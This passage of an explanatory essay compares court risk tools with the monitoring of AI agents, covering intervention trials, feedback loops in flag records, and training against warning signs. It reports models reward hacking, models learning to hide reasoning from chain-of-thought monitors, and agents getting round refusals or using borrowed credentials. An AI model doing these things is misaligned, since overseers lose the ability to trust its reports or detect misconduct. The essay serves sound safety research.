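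The figure for violence is the most relevant to SPJ. Of the 12 results it combines, 11 come from services for young people that adopted either the SAVRY or a points-based tool. In a Mississippi study of 110 young people, 2% of those assessed with the SAVRY faced a new violence charge, compared with 22% of the others. If the two groups were the same size, that means about one person was charged in the SAVRY group and 12 in the other. But violence didn't change at three of four sites in Arkansas that adopted the SAVRY, or at five of six sites in another study that covered both tools. These results are mildly encouraging for SPJ but don't establish that it prevents violence.

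A tool can't prevent harm if people ignore it. At one site, staff assessed only 42% of the young people they were supposed to. Sites that used the tools more consistently were more likely to reduce placements. After Kentucky made a risk tool mandatory, pretrial releases rose by 4%, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

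In a recent court trial, risk scores made no difference to judges' error rates. In an earlier trial, in Philadelphia in the 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 1,800 defendants' cases to judges with or without bail guidelines based on risk. Judges with the guidelines detained about as many people overall but were more likely to release those at low risk. Rearrest rates were similar, at 10% with the guidelines and 11% without. Risk tools mostly helped low-risk people in other studies too. Of the six that reported results by risk level, five found fewer restrictive placements for people at low risk, while results for people at high risk were mixed.

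An AI company could run a comparable trial by introducing a monitor for randomly chosen teams first and comparing all their sessions with those of the other teams. Suppose a million sessions normally led to 100 escalations, and the monitor covered half of the sessions and halved their escalation rate. The company would then expect about 25 escalations with the monitor and 50 without it. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap if the sessions were independent. If there were only one escalation in six million sessions, however, a company couldn't run such a trial in a reasonable time and would have to measure something more common, such as repeated attempts to get round a refusal.

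### A good predictor that made agents fail more often

Even when someone acts on every warning, the action can do more harm than good. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic to predict, at each step, whether an AI agent would fail its task. The critic's AUC was 0.94. When the critic predicted that failure was likely, it either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. An agent could take 15 actions and face up to three interventions.

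The researchers ran three agents on the same tasks with and without the critic. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts to answer, and ALFWorld contains household chores in a simulated home. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed. "Best" and "worst" refer to the four versions of the intervention, each of which paired one of the two actions with either adjusted or unadjusted probabilities.

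| Tasks | Agent | Without critic | With critic, best | With critic, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA the critic never helped, and it lowered MiniMax's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. On GAIA, a set of 30 harder tasks, MiniMax's success rate fell from 46.7% to 16.7% or lower. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, and the gains there were small.

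Nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, in runs where it would have succeeded straight away. The agent had the right answer, the critic undid it, and the agent took this as a sign that the answer was wrong. It then tried another strategy, such as an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions until the critic had used all three it was allowed. After that, the agent often failed to recover, even with plenty of steps left.

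To work out when intervening pays, Vasudev and colleagues use three rates. The failure rate without the critic is *p*. The critic rescues a share *r* of the runs that would have failed, and ruins a share *d* of those that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

*p r* − (1 − *p*) *d*

which is positive only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervening should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 points, and the actual gain was 4.7. This agreement is unsurprising because the predicted and actual gains come from the same runs. The 56% is also a rough estimate, because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks each time. The fuller test on 202 tasks also showed a gain of 2.8 points.

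When the researchers calculated the effect of intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, every agent gained on HotPotQA, by 4.0 to 7.7 points. MiniMax's large loss therefore came from false alarms, which a perfect critic would have avoided. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that a critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to correction.

The formula includes the critic's accuracy, but only inside *r* and *d*. If the critic flags a share *s* of failing runs and an intervention rescues a share *c* of those, then *r* = *s c*. If it flags a share *f* of successful runs and ruins a share *h* of those, then *d* = *f h*. Intervening helps when

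odds of failure before a flag × *s*/*f* > *h*/*c*

The left side is the odds of failure after a flag, as given by Bayes' rule. A better critic raises these odds, and a less disruptive or more effective intervention lowers the threshold they must exceed.

The timing of this critic's interventions was barely better than random. Qwen completed 57% of HotPotQA tasks without interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. This is surprising because the critic had an AUC of 0.94. However, the researchers measured that AUC on 1,372 samples from only 21 test tasks, so the critic may have been less accurate on the tasks where it intervened.

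Running an agent twice and having a perfect judge pick the better attempt would have gained 6.7 to 11 points, more than intervening with perfect predictions would have. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this approach for agents that are easily disrupted by corrections. It doesn't suit safety monitoring, because a second attempt can't undo harm done in the first, such as a leak of customer data.

The company also has to weigh harms differently when it monitors for escalations, since one incident may do far more damage than one failed task. In the million-session example, about 111 flagged sessions are harmless for every one that leads to serious misconduct. Suppose the company responds to each flag with a warning that prevents half of the incidents and ruins 10% of the harmless sessions. The warning is worthwhile if an incident does more than about 22 times as much damage as a ruined session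 (111 × 0.1/0.5). A shutdown that prevents every incident but ruins every harmless session is worthwhile only if an incident does more than about 111 times as much damage.

The company has to test on its own agents whether a warning will prevent half of the incidents, rather than assume that it will. In Anthropic's reruns, reminding Claude Mythos 5 of its limits right before a harmful step worked much better than reminding it three turns earlier. A small pilot can measure how many harmless sessions a warning ruins, but measuring how many escalations it prevents usually requires staged sessions.

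### A prevented incident looks like a false alarm

When a company acts on its monitor's flags, it also changes the records it uses to judge the monitor. In an invented example, 1,000 of a company's 10,000 sessions contain a borrowed credential, and the monitor flags all 1,000. If nobody intervened, 100 of the flagged sessions and 90 of the other 9,000 would lead to an escalation. The example shows what the company would record under three policies.

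| What the company does with flagged sessions | Escalations after a flag | Escalations without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them all running | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Stops 900, chosen at random | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Stops them all | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |

A borrowed credential seems worthless as a warning sign if the company stops 900 sessions, and seems to make an agent safer if the company stops all 1,000. A score refitted to those records would subtract points for a borrowed credential, so the next version of the monitor would leave the dangerous sessions running.

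The company can also make the opposite mistake by counting every stopped session as a prevented incident. It would then claim to have prevented 1,000 incidents when it had prevented 100.

Recording the outcome of a stopped session as unknown instead of harmless helps. Under the second policy, the company would then count ten escalations among the 100 sessions still running, which gives the correct risk of 10%. But this works only because the company chose at random which sessions to stop. Reviewers normally stop the sessions that worry them most. If they can recognise the safest 100 and leave only those running, perhaps two will escalate, and the company will estimate the risk at 2%.

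Researchers who study courts have the same problem with defendants whom judges jail. A study of sentencing in Virginia assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this assumption fails if judges also used facts that nobody recorded. An AI reviewer who reads the whole transcript will nearly always use facts that the score leaves out.

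A more reliable method is to exempt a few flagged sessions at random. If the company stops 950 of the 1,000 and watches the other 50, it should see about five escalations. That gives an estimate of 10%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 22%. The company has to allow about five escalations to get even this imprecise estimate, and it could reasonably refuse if an escalation means copying customer data out of the company. It could instead randomise between milder responses, such as withdrawing the credential or only logging the agent more closely. Or it could exempt only sessions just above the threshold, where it is least sure it should act.

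Random review of unflagged traffic, similar to OpenAI's audits, can find cases the monitor missed, but it can't show what agents would have done if they hadn't been stopped.

A company can learn some of what a flagged agent would have done by letting it continue but holding any irreversible command, such as deleting a log, until a person approves it. If the agent tries to switch off logging, the company records the attempt and blocks it. This shows what the agent does in its next few hundred steps, but not what it would have done next month. The agent may also behave differently once it notices that some commands are waiting for approval.

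The company can also restart stopped sessions in a sealed environment, using the same method as for testing a warning sign. This covers all the stopped sessions without putting anyone at risk, but the model may recognise the simulation. The company can check whether reruns match real use by also rerunning the 50 exempted sessions. If about 10% of them escalated in real use but only 1% do in reruns, the company shouldn't trust the reruns of the other 950.

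Every group also needs to be followed for the same length of time. A foundation reported that reoffending fell immediately after Kentucky adopted a new risk score, but Stevenson reanalysed the data and found that delays in processing cases had caused the apparent fall. An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing last week's sessions, which have had seven days to go wrong, with older sessions that have had 90.

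Stopping an agent also changes how to interpret the monitor's test results. Gao scored ten attempts at each AgentDojo task and let all ten run. A system that stops the agent at the first alarm would prevent later attempts, some of which might have been harmful or set off further false alarms. Gao therefore argues that such a system needs a separate test, and that whether intervening helps is a different question from how good the alarm is.

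### Training a model not to show the sign

A developer can also respond to a warning sign by changing the model. Penalising misbehaviour during training may make it rarer, but the model may only learn to hide the misbehaviour if the penalty targets the warning sign instead.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

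The next table puts these results on one scale, starting from 100. The middle two rows are estimates that assume hacks became more common at the same rate as the features associated with them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the reasoning didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |

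Hacking seems to have increased, and silent hacks became about four times as common, but a monitor that counted words about hacking would have shown a large improvement. Google could see the increase only because it also examined the solutions.

In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions of hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned which shortcuts worked. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any model it released.

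Written reasoning is worth protecting because it can be a very informative warning sign. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than checking only its actions and answers. GPT-4o could detect reward hacking this way in o3-mini, a stronger model. Light training with such a monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under enough training pressure, though, models learned to hide their intentions, as the blogger thezvi emphasises in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A developer who tries a little of this training may therefore see a real improvement and wrongly conclude that more would be better.

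A psychiatric patient may similarly learn that admitting to violent thoughts keeps him in hospital. If he stops mentioning them, his score on that item falls, but his psychologist knows less about his risk. If the developer penalises coding agents' closing reports for mentioning that they got round a refusal, agents will probably leave this out more often, and the reports could lose their value. It would be safer to penalise unauthorised use of the credential, as recorded in the database's access log, and never to penalise an agent for admitting it.

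Some of this pressure can arise without an explicit penalty. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. That version may misbehave least, or the monitor may be worst at recognising its misbehaviour. The developer can guard against this by keeping a second monitor, based on different evidence, out of both training and the choice between versions. If flags from the first monitor fall by 61% and flags from the second don't fall, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor.
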